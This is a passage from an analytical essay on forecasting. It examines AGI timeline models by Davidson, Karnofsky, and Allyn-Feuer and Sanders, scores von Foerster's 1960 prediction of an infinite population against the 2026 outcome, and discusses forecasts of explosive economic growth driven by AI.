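The middle column is the easiest way to judge a first-trial probability, because it converts the fraction into the time the project should take. Davidson favours a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a best guess of 1/300. He bases this on four comparisons. He lists eleven ambitious goals that scientific fields achieved, with a median of 75 years, and allows for the failures that such a list leaves out. He also considers how many transformative technologies researchers are now trying to build, how rarely such technologies have arrived, and how long famous mathematical conjectures stay open (about 1 in 170 is solved per year). He calls all four arguments fairly weak.

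One more year of failure barely changes the estimated chance of success in the next year. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, that chance falls from 1/364 to 1/365. The forecast for 2036 falls somewhat more, because there is one less year in which to succeed. With 65 failures and fifteen years to go, the three forecasts in the table become 8.4%, 4.0% and 1.4%. Decades of failure are therefore weak evidence that AI researchers will go on failing. Sixty-four failures would surprise only someone who had expected quick success. As Davidson points out, a forecaster who goes much below 5% for 2036 must have believed, before the research started, that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

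The start date matters little for the same reason. Starting the count in 2000, when by some estimates computers with roughly the power of a brain first became affordable, raises the probability from 4.2% to 4.8%, and starting in 1945 lowers it to 4.1%.

How we measure effort matters more. The number of AI researchers and the computing power they use have grown very fast, so a large share of all the effort ever made could fall between 2021 and 2036. Under his central assumptions, Davidson gets 8% when he measures effort by researchers' work and 15% when he measures it by computing power. He gave calendar time, researchers' work and computing power a weight of 30% each, and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. His central estimate is 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

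A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the model, called it "useless" because a "first trial" at building AGI has no clear meaning. That is true if the trials are taken literally, but the question behind the fraction, how long a project like this usually takes, is still meaningful, although people will disagree about which projects are similar. The model also leaves out all evidence of how close researchers are to AGI, which is a more serious limitation. Davidson thought in 2021 that this omission made his forecasts for the next few years too high, because AI systems were then so far from AGI. That reason weakens as AI systems improve, and eventually the omission will make the forecasts too low.

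### How much proof should a wild claim need?

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, used the report to answer people who find such forecasts too wild to take seriously. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he estimates the probability that AI will be able to automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He suggests that when people call a claim "too wild", they usually have in mind a simple way of looking at it that makes it very unlikely. For example, a founder who says her start-up will be the next Google may have good arguments, but hardly any start-ups become that successful, so she needs evidence strong enough to overcome that low prior.

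Karnofsky argues that his own claim needs much less evidence. Davidson's central estimates are 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Moving from these to Karnofsky's forecasts requires likelihood ratios of about 1.3, 6.7 and 8. The 2036 forecast needs only weak evidence beyond the prior. The 2060 and 2100 forecasts don't need extraordinary evidence, but they need much more than the twenty correlated posts in the previous section could provide.

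His second claim is much harder to defend. He believes there is a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in history, because AI will replace humans as the main force in the world and may go on to found a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on how we define them. If as many again lie ahead, a century picked at random has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

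Karnofsky says that this argument was his own biggest source of hesitation. His answer is that we did not pick this century at random. If people have billions of years ahead of them, we live very near the beginning, when the decisive events are more likely. Suppose that someone will found a galactic civilisation within the next 1,000 centuries, or that there is a 10% chance of it within the next 100. Either way, the chance for any one century is about 1 in 1,000. He admits that this is still about 100 times too low for his claim. To cover the rest, he points out that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and that people began trying to build AI less than a century ago. (He also uses long-run trends in economic growth, which have their own section below.)

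The 1 in 1,000 figure holds only if a galactic civilisation will come. Someone who gives that a 1% chance would start from 1 in 100,000. But the objection about centuries applies to what Karnofsky thinks AI will do. AI could automate scientific research by 2060 without making this the most important century of all time, so a reader can reject the galactic part of his argument and still accept his dates.

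### Ten steps and 0.4%

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) was an entry in Open Philanthropy's contest for essays on the future of AI. The judges had given probabilities of AGI by 2043 that ranged from about 10% to about 45%. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI who had done well in several forecasting tournaments. Both expected astonishing progress in AI.

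They reached such a low number partly because they define transformative AGI very strictly. It must do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for $25 an hour or less, and companies must already be using it on a large scale. An AI as intelligent as a human that wrote best-selling books and advised governments would not count if it cost too much to run. They think AI of this lesser kind may well exist by 2043, and that transformative AGI is rather likely by 2100.

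They then listed ten things that have to happen. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | Nobody yet knows how |
| AI learns new jobs faster than people do | 40% | Many skills take years of practice in the real world |
| The cost of running it falls below $25 an hour | 16% | This requires a roughly 100,000-fold improvement |
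| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | Robots still fail at basic tasks |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | AGI might need a billion silicon wafers |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | Governments will fear for jobs and security |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | An expensive superintelligence might advise caution |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | China might invade Taiwan |
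| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | Engineered diseases become easier to make |
| A depression does not derail progress | 95% | A severe one might cut off investment |
| All ten | 0.4% | |

For the algorithms, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders looked at tasks that should be much easier than AGI. They collected 31 predictions, made between 1940 and 2023, of when self-driving cars would arrive. They judged 27 too optimistic, and the dates for the other four had not yet passed. They concede that some predictions would be correct if pilot taxi services counted as the arrival of self-driving cars. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Seven years later there were about 200 approved AI tools for radiology and a worldwide shortage of radiologists. This record fits poorly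 with Karnofsky's view that past AI hype gives little reason to distrust careful forecasts today, although car companies' promises are not careful forecasts.

The step about learning relies on the fact that some practice can't be sped up. An AI that learns to make soufflés by trial and error needs as long for a hundred attempts as a human cook does. People take twenty to thirty years to grow up and train for a complex job. An AI that first appeared in the late 2030s and learned the same way would still be in training in 2043. Researchers might avoid this delay with realistic simulations, or by letting thousands of copies practise at once and share what they learn. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mention both possibilities but doubt that either would work for enough jobs in time.

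The lowest probability, 16%, comes from their estimate that the human brain performs between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ calculations a second. An H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, performed about 10¹⁵ in practice, and they assumed that a large customer could rent one for $2.50 an hour. An AI that needed as much computing power as a brain would therefore have cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour. Because the $25 must also pay for training and robot bodies, they think the cost must fall by a factor of at least 100,000. At the recent rate of progress, chips would give about 38 times as much computing for the money after fifteen years. More efficient software would have to cut the cost by a further factor of more than 2,000.

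This step depends mainly on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had earlier put it at about 10¹⁵ calculations a second and often used 10¹⁶ to be safe. With 10¹⁶, the same AI would have cost $25 an hour in 2023. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that a real neuron is about 1,000 times as complex as Cotra assumed and makes its calculations about 100 times as often. They accept that an AI might not need to copy all this activity to do the same work, and they give an 80% chance that AGI will need between a ten-thousandth of the brain's computing power and 10,000 times as much.

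### Why long products come out low

Ten factors that each look reasonable can have a tiny product. Suppose Allyn-Feuer and Sanders overestimated every chance of failure by a factor of two, so that the 60% chance of success should have been 80%, the 40% should have been 70%, and so on. The product would be 12%, thirty times their answer. Few people could say from experience whether a step of this kind has a 60% or an 80% chance, yet the final answer depends on ten such judgements. A forecaster who is a little too cautious at each step, for instance because he avoids going above 90%, will get a final probability that is far too low.

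The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His best-known example is from August 2015, when Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by multiplying six 50% chances, one for each stage of the race. Trump won. One surprising result doesn't prove the method is unreliable, and nobody seems to have collected enough cases to show that it does worse than a guess made without it.

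Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the criticism and wrote that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They said the method would be unfair if a forecaster overlooked other routes to the same result, or estimated each step as if the earlier ones had not happened. They say they avoided the first mistake by describing the steps in general terms, without assuming any particular kind of algorithm. To avoid the second, they gave chip production a much higher chance than they would have if AGI were not in prospect. They also raised their estimates of the risks of war and regulation, because governments would have more reason to act. They invited readers to insert their own numbers and predicted that few would get above 10%.

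Their reply is good on the second point, since many critics wrongly assume that they treated the steps as independent. It is weaker on the first, because several of the steps are matters of degree, and a great success in one can make up for a failure in another. Very efficient software would reduce the need for new chip factories, and very capable AI could do useful work with clumsy robots. The list is also lopsided, because the table has a row for the delay that a war over Taiwan might cause but none for the possibility that fear of a war might lead governments to fund AGI sooner. Both faults make the product too low, though it is hard to say by how much.

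### The chance that the argument is wrong

Any argument for a very small probability has a further problem, whatever its subject. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, were concerned with physicists' calculations that a particle accelerator would almost certainly not destroy the Earth. Such a calculation gives the probability of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

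P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument gives an event a probability of 1% but has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the event's probability is 20% if the argument is flawed. The total probability is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 2.9%. More than two thirds of that comes from the possibility of a flaw. An equally reliable argument that gave the event a probability of zero would lower the total only to 2%.

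Experts do make such mistakes. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. It released the energy of 15 million tons, because they had left out an important reaction. Ord and colleagues also describe a safety analysis for an accelerator at Brookhaven, in the United States, which put the risk of one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about thirty steps. If each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the analysis had estimated. After the accelerator had run for five years, two researchers found a flaw in the analysis. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower than the original, so a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

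If the argument for 0.4% proved flawed, a forecaster might use Davidson's central estimates instead, which suggest about 10% by 2043. With a 10% chance of a flaw, the formula gives a total of 1.4%. To stay below 1%, the forecaster would have to be about 94% sure that nothing important is wrong with ten uncertain steps, or 97% sure if the fallback estimate were 20%. Davidson's 10% is probably too high here, since his definition of AGI requires neither robots nor large-scale use. Even so, an estimate of about 1 or 2% is easier to defend than one under 1%.

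The same formula limits confidence in the other direction. Suppose an argument implies a 99% probability of AGI by some date, but has a 10% chance of being flawed, in which case the probability is 20%. The total is then 91%. Under these assumptions, no argument can move a forecast above 92% or below 2%. Ord and colleagues wrote about very small probabilities, but they say explicitly that the effect is symmetric. The limit also applies to the estimates of human extinction discussed in a later section.

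A second argument can narrow the limits if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. When physicists assessed the Large Hadron Collider, a newer accelerator near Geneva, they argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate at once. They added that black holes that didn't evaporate could not lose their electric charge, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that we can still see. The black holes could be a danger only if all three arguments failed. Nobody has given the 0.4% such independent support. Davidson's method is independent, but it gives a much higher number. Ord and colleagues also recommend checking what an argument implies about smaller events that we can observe sooner.

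### What had happened by late 2026

Davidson's model makes hardly any predictions of this kind. If no AI system yet meets his definition, there will have been six more failed years by the end of 2026. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the yearly chance will have fallen from 1/364 to 1/370. The chance of AGI by 2036 will have fallen from 4.2% to 2.6%, almost entirely because less time is left. Someone who has watched AI during those six years has far better evidence, but the model can't take it into account.

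None of the ten steps to transformative AGI is settled either, though there is new evidence about some of them. Waymo, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders described as struggling, now carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities. Cruise, whose driverless cars one of them regularly used, has closed its taxi service. Hinton's ten-year forecast for radiology expired in 2026, and hospitals still hire radiologists. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders have been roughly right on these two examples, and they had said that commercial success for self-driving cars within the decade would not surprise them.

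Progress in programming and mathematics counts against their argument. The coding agents and new proofs from the previous section should raise the 60% for algorithms. They are weaker evidence about learning, because a computer can check a program or a proof in moments, while AI can't practice running a restaurant or looking after a patient nearly as quickly. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave the same explanation for AI's early success at chess and Go, where one system played 44 million games in nine hours.

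Programmers also pay far less than $250,000 an hour for these agents, so for some skilled work an AI clearly doesn't need as much computing power as the paper attributes to a brain. The agents can't yet do nearly all jobs, and the remaining jobs may need much more computing, but a forecaster still has good reason to raise the 16%. Even raising it to 80% would bring the product to only 2%.

The steps that require avoiding disasters have become slightly more likely with time. China has not invaded Taiwan, and about a sixth of the period from 2023 to 2043 has passed. If the risk of war were the same every year, the 70% probability for the war step would now be about 74%. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect the danger to grow as AGI approaches, so the probability should have risen by less than that.

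Even if researchers solved all the problems of algorithms, learning and running costs tomorrow, the other seven probabilities would multiply to about 10%. Anyone who thinks transformative AGI by 2043 is likely must also disagree with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders about robots, chip factories, governments and wars. Progress in software has so far provided little direct evidence on those subjects.

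## The 1960 forecast of infinite population in November 2026

The two forecasts in the previous section can't be scored for years, but a much older forecast of an extreme outcome came due on Friday, 13 November 2026. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and two of his students wrote in the journal *Science* that the human population would approach infinity on that day. The population that day was about 8.3 billion, according to Interia's *Data końca świata 2026. Czy prognoza fizyka była błędna?* (2026). Yet the curve behind their forecast had stayed close to the real population for more than thirty years.

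### Twenty-four estimates and a date

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) began with 24 estimates of the world's population between the time of Christ and 1958. They discarded any that seemed to repeat another.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they run short of food, and then their numbers level off. Von Foerster and colleagues suspected that people are different because they can communicate. People who cooperate can protect one another against hunger and other dangers, and a large population may do this better than a small one. In that case the growth rate, meaning births minus deaths per person per year, would rise as the population rose. They fitted an equation with this property to the estimates and got

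N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The equation typically differed from the estimates by about 7%, and the final date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way.

They also argued that earlier generations could have found roughly the same date from the evidence of their time: Charlemagne to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They had to extend the curve only 4% beyond their own data. But the margin of 5.5 years shows only how precisely the data fix the date if the equation is right. It leaves out the chance that the equation is wrong, an omission Ord and colleagues also found in calculations of tiny risks.

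The curve fits the distant past badly. It gives a population of one about 200 billion years ago, but astronomers in 1960 thought the universe was only about 24 billion years old. Von Foerster and colleagues reported this and explained that their assumption about communication loses its meaning so far back, but they were less cautious about extending the curve into the future.

### Growth that becomes infinite on a fixed date

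In ordinary exponential growth, the growth rate r stays the same however large the population becomes:

dN/dt = rN, which gives N = N₀ · e^(rt)

At 1.5% a year, a population doubles every 47 years. It eventually becomes enormous, but it is finite on every date.

In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate is itself proportional to the population. If the rate is kN, then

dN/dt = kN²

The easiest way to solve this is to look at 1/N. Its rate of change is −(1/N²) · dN/dt, which equals −k. So 1/N falls by the same amount every year, in a straight line, until it reaches zero on some date T. Therefore 1/N = k(T − t), or

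N = C/(T − t), where C = 1/k

As t approaches T, the population grows without limit. The 1960 equation has almost exactly this form, because its exponent of 0.99 is nearly 1.

In the forecast, the population doubles each time the remaining time halves. With 67 years left in 1960, the first doubling would take about 33 years, the next 17 and the one after that 8. Infinitely many doublings fit into the 67 years, for the same reason that 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … adds up to 1. The annual growth rate is 1 divided by the number of years left, so it rises from 1.5% in 1960 to 10% when ten years are left.

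Some news reports confused the two kinds of growth. UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) called the model exponential, but an exponential curve has no doomsday. (Economists have fitted hyperbolic curves to world output as well, as the next section explains.)

### How serious was it?

The exact day was a joke, as 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The figure 2026.87 does fall in the middle of November, but its margin of error of several years was too wide to pick out a day. The paper's subtitle also made the infinite population conditional on people continuing to multiply as they had for the previous two thousand years. That conditional claim is nearly a matter of arithmetic, and no census could refute it.

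However, the authors also made unconditional claims. They wrote that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years. They concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would go on feeding everyone for at least three more generations, so people would be squeezed to death instead of starving. As a remedy, they proposed a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population steady, as a thermostat holds a temperature, which would require families of just over two children.

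Contemporaries disagreed about whether the paper was serious. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported the equations as earnest and scholarly. The demographer Ansley Coale wrote to *Science* in 1961 that most of his colleagues took the paper for a joke, according to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*. Von Foerster, who had trained as a magician, never made clear whether he was serious. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, by the historian Alan MacEachern, describes him defending the paper against its critics with a straight face. He once sent *Science* a withering reply to a letter, then had to rewrite it in a hurry when he learned that the letter was a joke.

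I think von Foerster and colleagues meant the curve and the warning seriously, but included the infinite population and used von Foerster's birthday as the date to get attention. They never gave a probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for their forecast. But their equation gives a population for every year, which we can compare with the actual population.

### Levels and growth rates

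The table compares the equation's predictions with rounded United Nations mid-year population estimates. The third column shows a forecast that starts from the actual 1960 population and assumes steady growth of 2% a year, which never reaches infinity.

| Year | 1960 equation (billions) | Steady 2% growth (billions) | UN estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
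| 1994 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 8.1 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 9.8 | 7.9 |

For three decades, the world's population was higher than the model predicted. The mathematician Brad Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that it was still slightly higher in 1994, halfway to the forecast date. MacEachern, quoted in the Nigerian Tribune's *2026* (2026), says the population began to fall short of the forecast in about 1993. He has also said that the model was more accurate than most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s, though its figure for 1975 was about 12% too low.

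These 34 years of good agreement were almost no evidence that the population was heading for infinity. In 1994 the equation was off by about 1%, and a forecast of steady growth was off by about 4%. Both errors are smaller than the 7% by which the equation typically missed the data it was based on, so a forecaster who saw only the 1994 population could hardly have told which forecast was right. In the terms used earlier, the likelihood ratio between them was close to 1. The forecasts differed greatly only in later years, and by 2010 the population was far below the equation's forecast.

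The growth rate distinguishes them much sooner. Under the equation, growth rises from 1.6% a year in 1963 to 1.9% in 1975 and 3.1% in 1994. The actual rate peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, a figure that IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) takes from ABC News, and averaged about 1.7% between 1975 and 1994. By 2020 it was below 1%, while the equation gives about 16%.

In 1963 the population was therefore growing faster than the equation required. It rose above the equation's curve, and the gap took thirty years to close. The two matched almost perfectly in 1994 only because the steepening curve was then overtaking a population whose growth was slowing. At that point the curve was rising about twice as fast as the population.

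People who compared population levels with the forecast drew the wrong lesson. In *Papers on World Population*, Umpleby lists two articles that *Science* published about the forecast's progress: James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). The second title was accurate, but population's lead over the forecast had shrunk from about 12% in 1975 to about 7% in 1987, and the growth rate had been below its peak for 24 years.

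Nobody could have known in 1963 that the growth rate had peaked. Growth rates are noisier than levels, and China's recovery from famine contributed to that year's peak. A careful forecaster might have waited ten or fifteen years before trusting the decline. Even so, they would have been warned by the late 1970s, when the gap between the model and the data became evident, according to *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025). That was about fifteen years before the actual and forecast population levels crossed.

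The growth rate is also a more general test, because under hyperbolic growth it has to rise every year, whatever the final date. If the population is lower than the equation predicts, a defender can keep the theory by postponing doomsday twenty years, but no later date would fit a growth rate that keeps falling.

### Why the curve failed

The feedback behind the curve is plausible. More people make more discoveries, and better technology lets more people survive. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025) writes this as two equations, one for population and one for human achievements, including knowledge and technology. Each quantity makes the other grow faster, and the resulting growth curve is a hyperbola.

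This loop continues only if people turn greater wealth into more surviving children, as they did for most of history. In the twentieth century, falling death rates at first sped up population growth, but then parents in one country after another chose to have fewer children than they could feed. The world's birth rate is now less than half what it was in 1960. Technology kept feeding a growing population, as von Foerster and colleagues had expected, but they wrongly assumed that a better-off population would also grow faster.

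In November 1960, after reading about the doomsday forecast in *Time*, a woman in Nova Scotia wrote von Foerster a letter that MacEachern later found in his papers. She was pregnant in middle age against her wishes and knew of other women in worse situations. She argued that overpopulation would soon take care of itself if women could have only the children they wanted. Von Foerster replied that he agreed wholeheartedly. Her letter was a single informal report with no data, but in it she identified the cause that the equation left out.

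MacEachern suggests that von Foerster may have been betting on this outcome all along, and that he was right. Like the Ebola warning of 2014, the paper may also have helped to prevent what it predicted, but I doubt that it helped much, because the growth rate peaked within three years of its publication. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) reports that warnings that help to prevent what they predict were one of the subjects at a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna on the predicted day.

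Even if families had not become smaller, the population would have fallen below the curve before 2026. Roughly a quarter of all people are women of childbearing age. If every one of them had a baby every year and nobody ever died, the population would grow by about 25% a year. The equation requires faster growth than that from the end of 2022. Anyone could have done this calculation in 1960, so an infinite population should have been given zero probability, however well the curve fitted past data.

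*When will androids outnumber humans? (2026)* derives the hyperbola as a first approximation to a more general growth law. The approximation holds only while the population has little effect on its own growth rate, and that effect is large near the date when the curve becomes infinite. A good fit to earlier data is therefore no reason to trust the curve there.

### Later dates

Later researchers have used the same hyperbola with different dates. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put the date at 2052, plus or minus ten years, which doesn't overlap with the original range of 2021 to 2032. The article *End of the world in 2026?* notes that a doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well if one raises the exponent from 0.99 to 1.17.

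Yakovenko refit the curve and got a date of 2030. He plotted 1/N against time, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line, and found that the line fits well from about 1800 to 2000. A slightly more complicated curve with the same final date fits from 1700. In his data, growth before 1700 followed a slower curve that reaches infinity only in 3130. This undermines the story about Charlemagne and Elizabeth I, because someone using his method on the earlier data would have predicted a date about 1,100 years later than the 1960 paper's.

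After 2000 the points leave the straight line, so Yakovenko adds a cut-off to keep the population finite:

N = C / √((T − t)² + τ²)

Here τ is 32 years. Far from T, the curve nearly matches the old hyperbola. Close to T, it flattens and then turns down, so the population peaks in 2030 instead of going to infinity. Yakovenko justifies the cut-off by arguing that the pace of growth cannot keep accelerating once it reaches the scale of a human lifetime.

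Each of these changes is reasonable on its own, and scientists should revise a model that fails. But if a forecaster may move the date whenever it doesn't fit the data, the date is no longer a prediction. The date is also hard to estimate precisely. Yakovenko points out that Johansen and Sornette tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 with data up to 2000 and got decent fits for all three by adjusting the exponent.

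The theory becomes harder still to test if its supporters expect growth to slow before the date arrives. Johansen and Sornette wrote that humanity might already have entered a transition in which the approach to infinity is smoothed out. Slower growth could then be read as the start of that transition, so both faster and slower growth would fit the theory, and neither would be much evidence for it. The 1960 forecast should therefore be scored by its own equation and date, and each refit should count as a new forecast with no track record.

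Yakovenko's version can at least be tested soon, because it predicts that the population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030. The UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. The population in November 2026 is about 8.3 billion, already above his maximum. He used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower than the UN's. They gave 8.06 billion for 2023, and with growth of about 70 million a year since then, the population would have passed his maximum on those figures too.

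## Forecasts of explosive economic growth from AI

The population curve of 1960 failed because people stopped having more children as they became richer. But a richer economy can still build more computers, and if AI running on those computers did people's work, growth might begin to accelerate again. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) examines whether this could cause explosive growth by 2100, meaning that world output grows by more than 30% in a year. Output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years, according to *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021). At 30% a year, it would double every two or three years.

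Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated about a 50% chance that AI would raise growth to 20–30% a year by 2050, and an 80% chance by 2100. If economists had strong reasons to expect 3% growth for the rest of the century, her forecasts would have to be wrong. Davidson found no such reasons. He concluded that explosive growth was plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation was plausible too.

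### How AI could speed up growth

Take a country whose machines and buildings are worth three years of its output. It invests a quarter of its output in new ones each year, and 5% of the old ones wear out. Its stock of capital grows by

0.25 × 1/3 − 0.05 ≈ 3.3% a year

A country can't grow for long just by investing more, because each additional machine adds less output than the one before if there are no extra workers to run it.

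If AI and robots could do all the work, this limit would disappear, because twice as many machines would produce twice as much. Growth would then depend on how much a machine produces in a year compared with what it costs. To grow by 30% a year, the country would need machines that produce 1.4 times their own value each year (0.25 × 1.4 − 0.05 = 0.30). Today's machines produce about a third of their value each year. If technology improved by 2% a year, they would take more than seventy years to reach 1.4 times.

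The gap might close much sooner if AI also did the research. More output would pay for more AI researchers, whose ideas would raise output further, and so on. Davidson thinks a similar loop between population and ideas drove growth until about 1880, when falling birth rates in the richest countries broke it. Since about 1900, output per person in the leading economies has grown steadily, at about 2% a year.

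Davidson also looked at models that economists had designed to explain this steady growth. Most of them predict explosive growth once he assumes that machines can replace workers almost completely. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because he added the same assumption to each of them. They are evidence about what would follow if AI could replace workers, but not about whether it will.

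### Twelve thousand years of output

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, derived a forecast from history without assuming anything about AI. He fitted a curve to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE in which the growth rate depends on the size of the economy:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is output, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth rises with size. Growth is steady if B is zero, but if B is positive, the curve reaches infinity on a finite date, like the population curve of 1960. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output would raise the growth rate by about 46%.

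Roodman also added random shocks to allow for events like an epidemic that delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. Even with these shocks, the median date for infinite output was 2047, and the chance that it would never happen was about 10⁻⁶⁹. Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports that the same model gives a 50% chance that growth will reach 30% by 2043.

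It would be a mistake to adopt 10⁻⁶⁹ as a probability, because the model itself may be wrong, as Ord and colleagues warned. Roodman noted that infinite output would violate the laws of physics. He suggested reading the result as a sign that output might still increase enormously, most plausibly through AI, or that the economy might collapse if it destroyed a resource it depends on. A post on the model from Open Philanthropy, where he worked, cites the failed population forecast of 1960 as a reason for humility.

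The growth rate exposes a problem here too. Without the shocks, a curve with this B that reaches infinity in 2047 has a growth rate in year t of

1 / (0.55 × (2047 − t))

Roodman's model implies annual growth of 3.9% in 2000, 6.5% in 2019 and 8.7% in 2026. At those rates, output should have risen about 2.6-fold between 2000 and 2019, but Roodman reports that it only doubled, which is growth of 3.7% a year. With the same value of B but growth of 3% in 2026, the model would predict explosive growth in about 2080 instead of 2043.

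### Objections and replies

For early dates such as 5000 BCE, Roodman's curve relies on estimates of world output that researchers made from rough guesses about population and living standards. In his data, annual growth first exceeded 0.03% in about 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took 6,400 years and the second took 500. If the next had been shorter in the same proportion, growth would have reached 30% a year in the 1940s.

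The same data fit a simpler account, in which growth was slow for thousands of years, rose once with the industrial revolution and then levelled off. Davidson replies that even someone who distrusts all these models knows that growth has risen a great deal over history, and that 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another rise. That is a good reason to give explosive growth some probability, but it doesn't determine how much.

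Another objection is that a few tasks AI can't do will hold everything else back. Suppose that AI does 90% of all work at no cost, that only people can do the remaining 10%, and that the economy needs both in fixed proportions. Once every worker has moved to the remaining tasks, output will have risen tenfold and can't rise any further. But a tenfold rise is enough for almost nine years of 30% annual growth. Bottlenecks of this kind rule out infinite output, but they rule out explosive growth only if companies adopt AI slowly. Spread over fifty years, the same tenfold rise adds less than 5% a year.

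Critics also point out that ideas are getting harder to find. The number of researchers has grown exponentially for about 80 years, while output per person has grown at only a constant rate. Roodman answers that growth can still accelerate if the number of researchers rises quickly enough. Doubling the number of workers and machines roughly doubles output if technology is fixed, and more than doubles it if technology also improves. Falling birth rates prevent the number of human researchers from rising fast enough. Whether AI researchers could multiply fast enough is an empirical question that I return to at the end of this section.

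The philosopher David Thorstad objects that people who expect AI to improve itself explosively rely on strong assumptions about growth and have not given enough evidence for them. Most economists seem to share his doubts. In the survey that Davidson used, experts expected output per person to grow by an average of 2.1% a year until 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, and all of them thought it at least 90% likely that the average would be below 5%. Growth of 30% a year is about 25 standard deviations above their estimate, so its probability is practically zero if their beliefs follow a normal distribution.

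However, the survey did not cover explosive growth, or any outcome that an expert thought less than 10% likely. The experts were shown growth figures for 1900–2000 only, and rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10. They were also forecasting average growth over many decades. If growth were 2% a year until 2090 and 30% a year for the next ten years, the average would be only about 5%. The experts clearly expected ordinary growth, but the near-zero probability of explosive growth comes from the bell curve Davidson fitted to their answers.

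### Shrinking an extreme estimate

A forecaster who expects 3% growth and reads a model that predicts 30% has to combine the two estimates. Karnofsky proposed a method in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), which was about donations to charity. He compares a restaurant whose three reviews average 5 stars with one whose 200 reviews average 4.75. Most people would trust the second more, because three reviews give a rough estimate and most restaurants aren't perfect.

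Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. If the prior and the error in the estimate are both normally distributed, the new estimate is an average of the two, each weighted by 1 divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation). Suppose a forecaster's prior for future growth is 3% with a standard deviation of 1, and a model gives 30% with an error of 10. Then

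(3/1 + 30/100) / (1/1 + 1/100) = 3.3/1.01 ≈ 3.3%

The model barely moves her. Her probability for growth above 15% remains below 1 in 10³¹.

Karnofsky argued that a claim can deserve less weight the more extreme it is. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate of X has an error that is also X, the new estimate is X/(X² + 1). This is about 0.1 when X is 10 and about 0.001 when X is 1,000. He used this against "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people unless he gets them. People who multiply the harm by a small fixed probability can always be made to pay, because the stranger can name a larger number.

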